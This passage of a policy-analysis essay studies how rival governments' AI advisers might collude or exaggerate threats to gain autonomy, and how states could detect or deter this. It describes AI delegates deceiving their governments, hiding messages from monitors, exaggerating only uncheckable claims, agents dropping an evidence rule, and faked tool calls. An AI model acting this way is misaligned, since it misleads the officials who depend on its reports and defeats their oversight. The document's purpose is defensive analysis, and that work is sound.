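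The test also can't detect cooperation that needs no messages, or a code that depends on a message's meaning. If the outsider is related to the delegates, it would also know any private convention they learned from shared training, and the score would shrink. Denamganaï proposes adding an outsider from a different developer, which should not have learned the convention.

### Working only from visible behaviour

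Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs a detector for agents that work for different organisations, none of which can look inside the others' models. It calculates five signals using only the agents' messages, timing and use of software tools. One is whether an agent's output predicts the result of a joint decision better than it should, and another is whether that link disappears when the analyst shuffles the agents' identities. The other three measure unusual wording, timing and tool use. The detector combines all five and sets its threshold using records of innocent behaviour.

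Nobody knows yet how well this method works, because Ghanem labels every number in the results as a placeholder for experiments still to come. It would also be hard to apply to governments, because the main signal requires many repetitions of similar situations and serious crises are rare.

Ghanem does derive a limit that applies to every test of this kind. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far colluding behaviour departs statistically from innocent behaviour, as seen from outside, and let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate. Then

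$$\text{share of collusion caught} \;\le\; \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.005 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no test can detect more than 6% of collusion. If the monitor sees only half of the messages, as a state watching one side might, the limit falls to about 4.5%.

Testing over many exchanges helps, because $\varepsilon$ adds up when the exchanges are independent. Over 100 of them it reaches 0.5, and the limit rises to 51%. Routine diplomacy might provide that many exchanges, but if a delegate colluded only in emergencies, there would be far fewer to test.

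### A screen that one state can run alone

Even a perfect detector of secret messages would miss a delegate that exaggerates without sending any. A government can look for exaggeration directly by checking its delegate's past claims about the rival against facts that emerge later. This requires only the delegate's reports and a source of facts that the delegate doesn't control.

The delegate first has to make claims that can be checked against events, such as "the rival will have 40 launchers in place by June" rather than "the rival is becoming more aggressive." Before anyone knows the outcome, reviewers note which direction of error would increase the delegate's own authority. For example, overstating a missile's speed would increase it, because humans would appear to have less time to approve a response, while overstating the rival's wheat harvest would have no such effect.

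Once the facts are known, the government compares the delegate's errors on claims that affect its authority with its errors on claims that don't. A delegate that simply overrates the rival will tend to overstate both kinds, while a self-serving one will skew only the first. Suppose a delegate errs in its own favour on 15 of 20 claims that affect its authority, and overstates only 10 of 20 that don't. An honest delegate whose errors were equally likely to fall either way would err in its own favour on 15 or more of the first 20 about 2% of the time.

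Bad intelligence could produce the same pattern as collusion, so human analysts should make their own estimates from the material the AI systems used. If the analysts make the same mistakes as the systems, the material is probably the cause. If their estimates differ from the systems', something besides the material probably influenced the results. The American Army and Air Force, for example, reached different estimates of Soviet missiles from the same intelligence.

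A government would want to check after every claim, but if it repeats an ordinary statistical test often enough, even an honest delegate will eventually fail by chance. Rose and colleagues describe a test that avoids this problem, based on Ville's inequality. Suppose an honest delegate's errors favour its own authority half the time and a self-serving delegate's do so three quarters of the time. The government starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 (0.75 divided by 0.5) after each error that favours the delegate, and multiplies it by 0.5 (0.25 divided by 0.5) after each error that does not.

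For an honest delegate, these changes cancel out on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the checks continue. The 15 errors out of 20 raise the score only to about 14. A self-serving delegate of the kind described would typically reach 100 after about 35 claims. If its errors favoured it only 60% of the time, reaching 100 would take about 230 claims, even with the multipliers adjusted to 1.2 and 0.8, so a slight bias could go unproven for years.

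The calculation treats each claim as separate evidence, so ten reports based on the same spy should count as one. The government should compare a claim about the rival's current arsenal with what the rival had when the claim was made, since a false warning can come true later. It should ask the delegate for its best estimate as well as its worst case. Otherwise, the government may punish the delegate for caution it had asked for.

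A delegate that knew about the screen could exaggerate only in claims that nobody can check, particularly those about the rival's intentions. The government could watch whether the share of such claims grows, but it couldn't score them.

The screen finds a self-serving adviser whether or not it has a partner. A change of AI system on the other side might help show whether there is one. If Beijing replaced its delegate and the American delegate soon exaggerated less, while Chinese forces stayed the same, the American delegate might have been relying on the old Chinese one. This would be a crude version of the laboratory test, because a government that replaces its AI system has often changed other things as well.

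### Why most alarms could be false

If collusion is rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false even when it makes few mistakes. In committee discussions, the best version of Mohsin and Rahman's probe trained on free choices caught 45% of collusion attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate. At a stricter threshold, with false alarms in 0.1% of honest cases, it caught 24%. Suppose a government applied it to 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 were collusive:

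| False-alarm rate | Collusive exchanges caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 10 | 71% |
| 4%, though the government believes it is 1% | 45 | 396 | 10% |

Alarms at the stricter threshold are much more likely to be correct, but they miss three quarters of the collusion. If only 10 of the exchanges were collusive, about 4% of the alarms in the first row would be correct.

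The last row assumes that the probe still catches 45% but gives more false alarms in a new setting. Mohsin and Rahman saw shifts of this size when they moved their better probe between committee decisions and code review. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. They could measure the shift because they knew which agents were honest. A ministry could set a threshold only by assuming that some of its past exchanges were innocent.

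Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were unrelated. With two detectors like the one in the first row, about 20 collusive exchanges and one honest one would set off both. But two probes might react to the same innocent thing, such as the secret instructions that every delegate has. A rival that knew how the detectors worked might also trigger them on purpose, to make a government distrust a delegate that was serving it well.

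## What one state can do to prevent collusion

Detectors miss much collusion and flag honest systems, so a government would do better to make collusion unattractive. Economists have studied how to do this since the 1980s, mostly in cases involving foremen, auditors and regulators.

### Supervisors who side with the people they watch

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) describes an organisation in which a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent who does the work. In his example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the principal can see every payment between the people involved, he can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a flat wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. The worker earns less when the engineer reports more faulty pieces.

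Paying the engineer a flat wage no longer ensures honest reports once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Suppose a bad report would leave the worker 10 worse off. If the worker can give up less than 10 to do the engineer a favour in return for hiding the faults, both of them gain, and an engineer on a flat wage loses nothing by agreeing. Tirole, who calls this case extreme, finds that the engineer's reports are then worthless and the principal wouldn't hire an engineer. If the principal can also observe something connected to the true quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that and recover some of the value of the reports.

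The principal could also outbid the worker. An engineer who earns 11 for each fault proven won't hide one for 10. Tirole thinks most hidden rewards are favours such as a quiet shop floor or a later job offer, since money leaves evidence. Favours tend to be worth less to the engineer than they cost the worker, so a smaller reward may be enough. If a favour costs the worker 10 but is worth only 6 to the engineer, the principal can offer 7.

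A contract is collusion-proof if the people under it can't gain by making a side deal. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, work out which contracts are collusion-proof when the colluders also keep secrets from each other. Their *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) covers agents whose private information is related, as two analysts' views of the same army would be. The principal, who offers the contract, loses nothing by considering only weakly collusion-proof contracts, but even the best of these falls short of the full efficiency the principal could reach if the agents didn't collude. Comparing two AI advisers' answers to the same question is therefore a weaker check if they can agree on the answers first.

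An AI delegate can also collude without lying, by not looking at the evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case where the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. A delegate that never examined a batch of intercepts would have no proof to suppress, and nobody could catch it in a false statement. A government can guard against this by deciding itself what the delegate must read.

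Some side deals help the principal, and *Regulating trade among agents* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1990) examines how to regulate them. Two workers who can see each other's effort when their employer can't may hold each other to a higher standard than any contract would. If they see no more than the employer does, they are more likely to use a deal to undo the employer's incentives, for instance by sharing a bonus meant to make them compete. Contact between rival states' delegates could likewise be useful if each could verify facts about the other side that its own government couldn't.

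### What changes with an AI delegate

In these models, a single employer sets the terms for all the agents. The United States, however, can decide what its own AI delegate gains by exposing China's, but it can't control what China's delegate offers it to stay silent.

It is also unclear what counts as a reward for an AI system, which may not want money as an engineer does. In machine learning, a reward is a score that developers use to adjust a model during training, and a model trained this way need not want high scores. Computing power or autonomy would be a reward only for a delegate that wanted it, and offering either would be self-defeating, because the government would be giving up the same things it feared a disloyal delegate would take.

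Unlike an employer, a government can test copies of its delegate thousands of times. It could also send the delegate fake offers that appear to come from the other side. In the earlier example, an understanding was worth 4 per period, staying out of one was worth 2, and a failed approach got a delegate shut down. If accepting a fake offer also gets the delegate shut down, and at least half the offers it receives are fake, it does no better by accepting than by refusing. This works only if the delegate can't tell fake offers from real ones, and it doesn't prevent a tacit understanding, which needs no offer.

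### Rewarding exposure

An understanding between delegates lasts only if each has a discount factor of at least $(w-t)/(w-p)$. Here $w$ is the one-time reward for exposing the other, $t$ is the value of each period of tension, and $p$ is the value of each period after the understanding collapses. With the earlier figures of 7, 4 and 2, the threshold is 0.6.

The government can raise $w$ by rewarding a delegate for exposing collusion, but a patient delegate needs a very large reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would expose the collusion only if $w$ were above 22, more than three times the original figure.

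Large rewards also encourage false accusations. Suppose a delegate gains 15 if its government believes an accusation and loses 20 if the government finds that it invented the evidence. Inventing evidence then benefits the delegate on average unless the government detects at least 43% of the fakes. If the gain is 30, the government has to detect at least 60%. The government should therefore reward only proof that it can check without the delegate's help.

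Whether collusion lasts also depends on how the government treats a delegate that admits to it. If the government scraps the delegate, $p$ falls to 0 and the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.43, which makes collusion easier to sustain. If it lets the delegate continue on terms worth 3 per period, the threshold rises to 0.75. Competition authorities follow the same logic when they spare the first company that confesses to a cartel. The policy is uncomfortable for a government, which would have to keep using a system that had colluded against it, or at least credibly promise to.

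### Replacing the delegate

Tirole argues that long relationships make hidden bargains easier to enforce, so organisations may want to keep them short. He gives the examples of French senior civil servants who move between posts, and consultants who leave when the job is done. The drawback is that newcomers know less. A state could do the same with an AI delegate by replacing it often. This lowers the system's effective discount factor if it doesn't care what happens after it is gone. The table starts from a discount factor of 0.9.

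| Chance of replacement each year | Effective discount factor | Exposure pays if $w$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 22 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 9.1 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 6.3 |

With a 40% chance of replacement, the original reward of 7 is enough to break the understanding. Replacement and rewards also work well together, because with a 20% chance the government needs to add only a little over 2 to the reward.

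Replacing the delegate doesn't prevent collusion if the successor shares the old system's goals. The delegate then counts its successor's gains as its own, and its discount factor stays at 0.9 however often the government replaces it. Even a slight overlap in goals is enough. In the 40% case, the delegate again does better by keeping quiet if it values its successors' gains at just 5% of its own, provided that they do the same and the other side's delegate keeps dealing with them. A new version from the same developer, trained on similar data and perhaps partly on the old version's output, could easily share its goals to that extent.

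The successor would also need to learn of the old system's understanding with the rival's system, and it might do so from the old system's records. In Cahyono's experiments, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion completely. But a ministry that wiped its delegate's memory would lose what the delegate had learned about the rival.

The government could instead announce a fixed date for retiring its delegate. Strict game theory predicts that the collusion would then fail, because the delegates would have no reason to cooperate in the last period, therefore none in the period before it, and so on back to the first. But Tirole points to work by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showing that cooperation can survive a known end date if the players are unsure about each other, as rival delegates surely would be.

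Another drawback of frequent replacement is that it may break up collusion but strengthen the delegates' parallel interest in tension. That interest would lead to much the same warnings. In the example of calm, tension and crisis, a delegate that expected to be gone next year preferred tension even without a partner.

### Making tension unrewarding

A more direct approach is to keep the delegate from gaining by tension. In the same example, the delegate's autonomy was worth 2 to it in calm and 6 under tension. If the government fixed the delegate's autonomy at a level worth 4 in all conditions, calm would be worth 3.9 to the delegate and tension 2, after subtracting the expected loss from war. The delegate would then prefer calm and have no reason to join an understanding that kept tension high. The government could still let autonomy vary somewhat with tension. The delegate would prefer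 calm as long as the gap in autonomy's value stayed below 1.9, slightly less than half the original gap of 4.

In practice, officials would set the delegate's powers and computing budget by a rule, on a fixed schedule, without consulting its threat reports. Tirole expects organisations that fear collusion to rely on impersonal rules because these leave the supervisor no discretion to sell. But rules also apply when they shouldn't. If missiles really could arrive within minutes, a rule against giving the system more freedom might leave the country undefended. An exception for emergencies would restore the incentive to declare one, unless people used separate sensors to decide whether there was an emergency.

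Fixed autonomy also resembles the engineer's flat wage. It removes the delegate's own reason to exaggerate, but leaves the delegate with little to lose by accepting a better offer from the other side's delegate, such as a share in a joint successor. Fixed autonomy would work best alongside some reward for exposing such offers.

### Dividing the work and mixing the models

In the 1950s the US Air Force both estimated the number of Soviet missiles and asked for American ones to match them. A government could avoid this conflict of interest by having one AI system assess the rival and another plan the forces, so that the first gains nothing when the second asks for more. The assessor might still have other goals that tension would serve. The division also slows planning, and the Pentagon built Agent Network to get from intelligence to options faster.

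Dividing the work between two AI systems helps only if they don't collude. If they do, close supervision from the top loses some of its advantage over delegation. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee 2006), a survey of the theory, finds that collusion typically widens the range of cases in which delegating decisions does as well as any arrangement could, given what the principal doesn't know. Even so, a government would be unwise to put one AI system in charge of the other when it can't verify the goals of either.

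The systems are less likely to share goals or errors if different developers built them. If 10% of models had a dangerous goal, there would be a 1% chance that two unrelated models both had one, and a 10% chance that two copies of the same model did. Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, because they learn from much of the same text. In Cahyono's experiments, collusion still returned in most runs that paired models from different developers. A government also has few strong models to choose from, and is unlikely to want its rival's.

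Different origins may also make hidden messages harder to send. In an experiment by Motwani and others, described by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-4, now a very old model, got secret messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time. The success rate rose significantly when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. A state can disrupt such messages on its own by having another program reword everything from the other side before its delegate reads it. Hammond and colleagues mention rewording as a possible defence, but warn that watermarks, a closely related kind of hidden signal, survive it surprisingly well. Rewording is also awkward in diplomacy, where one word can change the meaning of a treaty, so the delegate could work from the reworded text while human lawyers read the original.

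### Team B and the danger of a second opinion

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts assess Soviet strategic aims from the same secret intelligence that the agency's own analysts used. The historian Richard Pipes led the group, known as Team B, and most of its members already thought the agency too complacent. They concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. They predicted it might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. When they found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, they suggested that the Soviet Union might already be using one in secret.

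It was reasonable to ask for a challenge to the CIA's estimates, because the agency had underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s. Team B's defenders also say that CIA analysts wrongly assumed Soviet planners thought as American ones did. But a group chosen because it expects the worst will probably conclude that its fears are justified. A ministry could make the same mistake if it decided that its AI adviser gave too few warnings and looked for a second model that gave more.

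Adding a second assessor can lead a government to overestimate the threat even if both assessors are honest. Suppose each estimates the number of missiles the rival has, with independent, unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of 40. A cautious government that always plans for the higher estimate will overestimate by about 23 missiles on average, and with three assessors by about 34. If it averages two estimates instead, it has no bias, and the standard deviation of the error falls to about 28. So the government should decide how to combine the estimates before it sees them. It should also choose assessors by their record of accuracy, since a tendency to give higher or lower estimates than other assessors is not evidence of accuracy.

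### Keeping human sources

Most of these measures need some facts that the delegate doesn't control. Satellites provide some of them, but they can't show what a rival's AI system is telling its government. A human source in Beijing might be able to find that out. Gordievsky did something similar for Britain when he revealed that KGB officers were sending Moscow alarming reports they didn't believe. If American officials learned from such a source that both delegates were making matching false claims, they would at least know where to look for collusion.

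Human sources are slow and few, and some work for the other side. They can also share the fault they are supposed to catch, as those KGB officers did when they wrote what headquarters wanted. They are little use as a check if decision makers see only the delegate's summaries of their reports, so a government would need to keep some officers who read the originals and can form a view without the delegate. That is expensive, and it will look wasteful in every year when the delegate turns out to be right.

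### Training against collusion

Developers might also train a delegate not to collude. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *PROVE*, on a habit much like the one Cahyono studied. Again, two agents may accept each other's work only after receiving a complete log, but the log is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. After each of the ten episodes, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right. The work is correct 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rule usually learns that it was wrong. Both agents soon start accepting work without the log, which Luo and colleagues call collusion.

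Penalising an agent for accepting faulty work seems the natural answer, but Luo and colleagues show that the penalty has to grow as the agents improve. Say a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra $\lambda$. If $c$ is the chance that the work is correct, an agent without the log still does better by accepting whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4c-2}{1-c}$$

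At 87%, the extra penalty has to be about 11. It would have to be 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%.

PROVE instead rewards agents for basing their verdicts on evidence. An agent that has received the log earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it gets 0 for rejecting and loses 1 for accepting, even if the work was fine. The method scores each message, verdict and private note separately, by the outcome it affected, so a correct rejection is still rewarded when the rest of the run went badly. The agents also earn a reward for solving their own tasks. Luo and colleagues found that after four rounds of training, agents solved 86.7% of their tasks with this reward and 80.8% without it.

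Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on 192 interactions of six episodes each. On ten new series of tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. Ten untrained models, including the original Qwen3.6-27B, colluded in 14% to 85% of episodes on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best at the tasks, colluded in 82%, so buying a more capable model would not have solved the problem.

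A state can train only its own delegate, so the most relevant test paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts and its untrained partner did so in 69%, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with an untrained partner. This kind of collusion requires both agents to accept without the log, which happened in only 8.5% of episodes.

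Trained agents were still usually told that their rejections were wrong, but they concluded that the rule should be relaxed in 32% of cases, down from 78% before training. Even after writing that conclusion in their notes, they accepted without the log only 9% of the time in the next episode, down from 72%. A ministry can't avoid such feedback, because a delegate that insists on evidence will sometimes be late with a true warning and be criticized for it.

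Luo and colleagues used one model, one rule and one kind of environment. Their method also needs a check that the agents can't tamper with, in this case a program that looks for the log in the messages. They say the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, and most claims about a rival's intentions depend on such evidence. A ministry could still use it for narrower claims, such as by requiring the original image for every missile launcher its delegate reports. It would have to store the images where the delegate can't alter them. Luo and colleagues note that agents in the Hugging Face attack faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

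The larger uncertainty is whether such training would work against a real conspiracy. As in Cahyono's experiment, neither agent had to offer the other anything. A delegate with goals of its own could follow the evidence rule throughout training and still accept a counterpart's offer of something it wanted.

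## What rival states can do together to prevent collusion

Two rival governments both lose if their AI delegates deceive them, but either may gain if only its rival is deceived. In the bargaining example, B would concede at most 0.75 of the disputed good with honest advice. If B's delegate told it that A would win a war with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, B would concede up to 0.95, and A would not want to correct the mistake. But the same lie makes B build more weapons. In the arms-race example, A ends up with 3.5 units of arms instead of 2.5 if only B's delegate exaggerates by half. So A might welcome B's mistake just before signing a deal, but regret it over years of rearmament.

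Suppose A discovers that both delegates are exaggerating by half, which would lead each country to 10 units of arms. If A quietly replaces its own delegate, its arms fall to 3.5 units. Telling B as well would lower them by only one more unit, to 2.5, and would reveal how much A knows about the secret advice B receives. A therefore gets most of the benefit by saying nothing. The two governments could promise to warn each other. They would find this easiest to agree on while neither knows whose delegate will go wrong, though either might break the promise later.

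### A warning from an enemy

If Washington told Beijing "your AI is working with ours", Beijing would have good reason to suspect disinformation, because a false warning might lead Beijing to switch off its best system. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 1% chance that their AI is colluding. They think Washington would warn them 80% of the time if it were, and would give a false warning 5% of the time if it weren't. A warning would raise their estimate of the chance of collusion to about 14%. If they put the false warning rate at 20%, their estimate would rise to only about 4%. It would pass 50% only if they put that rate below about 0.8%.

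Even 14% is ample reason to investigate. But Chinese officials might well ask their delegate to assess the warning. A disloyal delegate would call it disinformation, and an honest one might too, so Beijing would need people who could investigate it without the delegate's help.

Washington could make its warning more credible by first switching off its own delegate while Chinese observers watched. Suppose a sound delegate is worth 10 a year to Washington, and tricking Beijing into switching off its delegate is worth 8. A bluff would then leave Washington 2 a year worse off even if it worked, whereas a government that distrusts its delegate loses little by switching it off. The shutdown would not show that Washington was sincere if it was about to replace the system anyway or had a hidden copy.

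Evidence that Beijing can check for itself would be better still. If American investigators had found a secret code between the delegates, they could hand over the key. Beijing could then use it to write a new message, pose as the American delegate and see whether its own delegate obeyed. This would be stronger evidence than using the key to decode old messages, since a forger could design a code to fit those. If the delegates had only a tacit understanding, there would be no key, and Washington could only prove that particular reports were false, for example by inviting Chinese officers to a base where their delegate claims to have found missiles.

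### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are building a channel that could carry such warnings, though neither government has announced it for that purpose. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

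After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange by November, while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised one in November. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying that it "respects the US side's wording".

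US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

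The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

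The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear from press reports whether it took place.

A rule that a person must approve each attack would do little against a delegate that works by giving advice, as Agent-5 did in *AI 2027*. The person would still give the order, but would base it on the delegate's assessment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must remain with humans.

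The incident channel may also be too narrow. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* say that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need technical staff, a way to protect sensitive information, and an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Two delegates that coordinated their exaggerations wouldn't qualify, because they would cause no visible harm. To cover such cases, the definition of an incident would have to include any discovery that a country's own delegate had misreported the other side.

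The governments may not have settled these details yet. The Chinese commentator 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the November talks to take up which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how the first country could assure the second that the attack wasn't deliberate. The same problem would arise with a warning about collusion.

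Military officers might handle a warning about false missile estimates better than trade officials. The US and Chinese defence departments held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November, according to UA.News' *美国和中国同意发展危机沟通机制*. However, China suspended military hotlines in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two sides have used them little since agreeing to restore them in 2023. Colluding AI delegates could therefore try to prevent contact between officials by provoking a quarrel that closed the line.

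### Military data, joint tests and inspections

Governments can also exchange military data directly, so that each can compare its delegate's claims with figures from the other side. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. If one site in ten had a false declaration, 18 random visits would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one. A delegate that wanted to exaggerate the rival's forces would then have to claim that the rival was hiding weapons at undeclared sites, which is harder to disprove. The checks also depend on both governments continuing to cooperate. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

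People should use original records to prepare and compare the figures each state declares. If colluding AI delegates did this work, one could insert a suspicious error into its country's declaration and the other could pretend to discover it.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, offer a Cold War precedent for joint tests of AI models, though they discuss it in the broader context of verifying promises about AI. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to compare ways of estimating a bomb's power. The two governments could do something similar without revealing their AI delegates. Each could secretly train a collusive goal into some copies of a freely available model, mix them with honest copies, and let the other side's scientists try to find the collusive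 ones. Both sides would learn which detection methods worked on test cases that the methods' inventors hadn't designed.

Testing the real delegates together would be more informative but much riskier. Each government would have to let its rival study either a system that contains its secrets or a copy without them, which might behave differently. The test would also put the two delegates in contact, perhaps for the first time.

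Inspectors need tools that don't depend on the delegates. Brundage and Werner expect countries to verify promises about AI mainly by tracking computing power. *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes a detailed version of this for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 2026). The initial equipment would cost less than 10 billion dollars, and the system would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

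Monitoring computing power would help inspectors find a large secret training project, but it could miss collusion between two AI delegates, which need very little computing power to mislead their governments. Inspectors would also have to ensure that the suspected delegates hadn't written the monitoring software or chosen which readings people saw. Simple sensors that each country could build and test for itself would be safer than a sophisticated system that neither understood.

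### The cost of keeping delegates apart

Governments could forbid their delegates to communicate at all, but that would also end automated contact that might prevent accidents. If an American drone lost its navigation signal and drifted towards a Chinese warship, two automated systems could exchange the drone's position and a distress message within a second, while officers using a hotline might take twenty minutes. A complete ban would also rule out what happened in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks, where the agents often reached a truce by talking to each other and then asked a human to decide.

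Suppose that an automated link lowers the yearly chance of accidental war from 0.3% to 0.2%, and that such a war would do 10,000 units of harm. The link then prevents an average of 10 units of harm a year. If collusion would do 200 units of harm a year, the link is worth having as long as it raises the chance of collusion by less than five percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, but if the war would be a nuclear one, even a small reduction in its probability could justify some risk of collusion.

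A narrow link would keep much of the benefit. Suppose the systems could send only 16 fixed messages, such as "this aircraft is out of control". Each message would carry at most 4 bits of information, so ten a day would carry at most about 14,600 bits a year, or roughly one page of ordinary text. A delegate could also hide information in the timing of its messages, but software could send them at fixed intervals except in an emergency. Better still, simple programs connected to the aircraft's sensors could send the messages without involving the delegates.

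### One system for both states

Rival states could share one AI delegate instead of policing contact between two. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask how an agent should serve two principals who want different things and disagree about the facts. They show that both principals may prefer another rule to the natural one of giving each principal's interests a fixed weight.

In one example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever guessed its colour correctly, each expects to get 0.9 × 30, or 27, on average. Both prefer this rule to an even split because each thinks they will probably win.

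More generally, the robot should multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to what the robot observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight becomes nine times his. Small differences in accuracy also add up. If two states start with equal weights, and one gives a 60% chance to each of ten events that happen while the other gives 50%, the first ends up with about 86% of the weight.

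Under this rule, a government whose old delegate had misled it would make bad predictions and steadily lose influence over the shared system. It would then want to leave, even though it had gladly accepted the rule. This is the commitment problem Fearon describes. Critch and Russell also assume that both principals know the agent's policy and what the other believed when they created it, but intelligence services work hard to keep rivals from learning what their own government believes.

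Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries share an AI developer rather than a delegate. Leading American and Chinese AI companies would merge into one laboratory with government funding. It would produce a single base model, each country would receive a version adapted to its own politics and values, and the two countries would split the computing power for running it about equally. Neither could gain a decisive lead from a better model as long as the joint laboratory remained the best in the world. Goldstein and Salib want it to be the best because a country that merely promised to share its models might secretly keep a better one. But a country could still be tempted to build a rival laboratory in secret.

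A joint laboratory could develop AI more cautiously, since neither country would have to rush to keep up with the other. Researchers from both countries could also examine the same model. But two AI delegates derived from one base model could easily share a hidden goal.

With an AI mediator, each state would keep its own delegate. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that a mediator should influence which AI agents people deploy, before the agents meet. In one example, two parties choose agents to bargain over a contract, and the second party can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Without a mediator, each party gets a payoff of 3.90. If the mediator bans the tool, the first party gets 4.62 and the second 3.85, so the first could easily compensate the second for its loss. A commercial platform can impose such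 a ban, but two states would have to agree to one and verify compliance.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also describe a mediator that coordinates the parties by privately recommending a choice to each. States should be wary of this, because private signals from a shared source would let two delegates coordinate in secret. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, a public coin toss would work as well.

Some mediation needs no AI. Each government could enter the least it would accept into a short program that reports only whether a settlement is possible, and both could read every line of the code. Each would still be tempted to enter more than its true minimum. The program also couldn't correct bad advice. If each delegate had overstated its own side's chance of winning by 0.2, as in the earlier example, the program would correctly report that no deal satisfied both governments.

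### Does sharing remove collusion?

A single shared delegate can't collude with a second one, but it can still deceive both states, with no rival system to expose it. The joint successor in *AI 2027* did this. If each newly built delegate has a 10% chance of being disloyal, as in the earlier example of mixing models, a shared one deceives both governments 10% of the time. Two delegates built independently deceive both governments only 1% of the time, but there is an 18% chance that exactly one is disloyal.

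If two disloyal delegates always cover for each other, and an honest one exposes a disloyal one with probability $e$, the chance that at least one government stays deceived is

$$0.01 + 0.18(1-e)$$

This is below 10% only if $e$ is above 50%. If scrutiny by both countries halved the shared delegate's chance of being disloyal, $e$ would have to be above 78%. Exposure also helps only if the other government believes it, so the case for separate delegates depends heavily on making cross-border warnings credible. A government that mainly wants to avoid both sides being deceived at once should prefer separate delegates even if exposure never works, because the chance of that is 1% with separate delegates and 5% with a shared one, even if scrutiny halves the shared delegate's risk.

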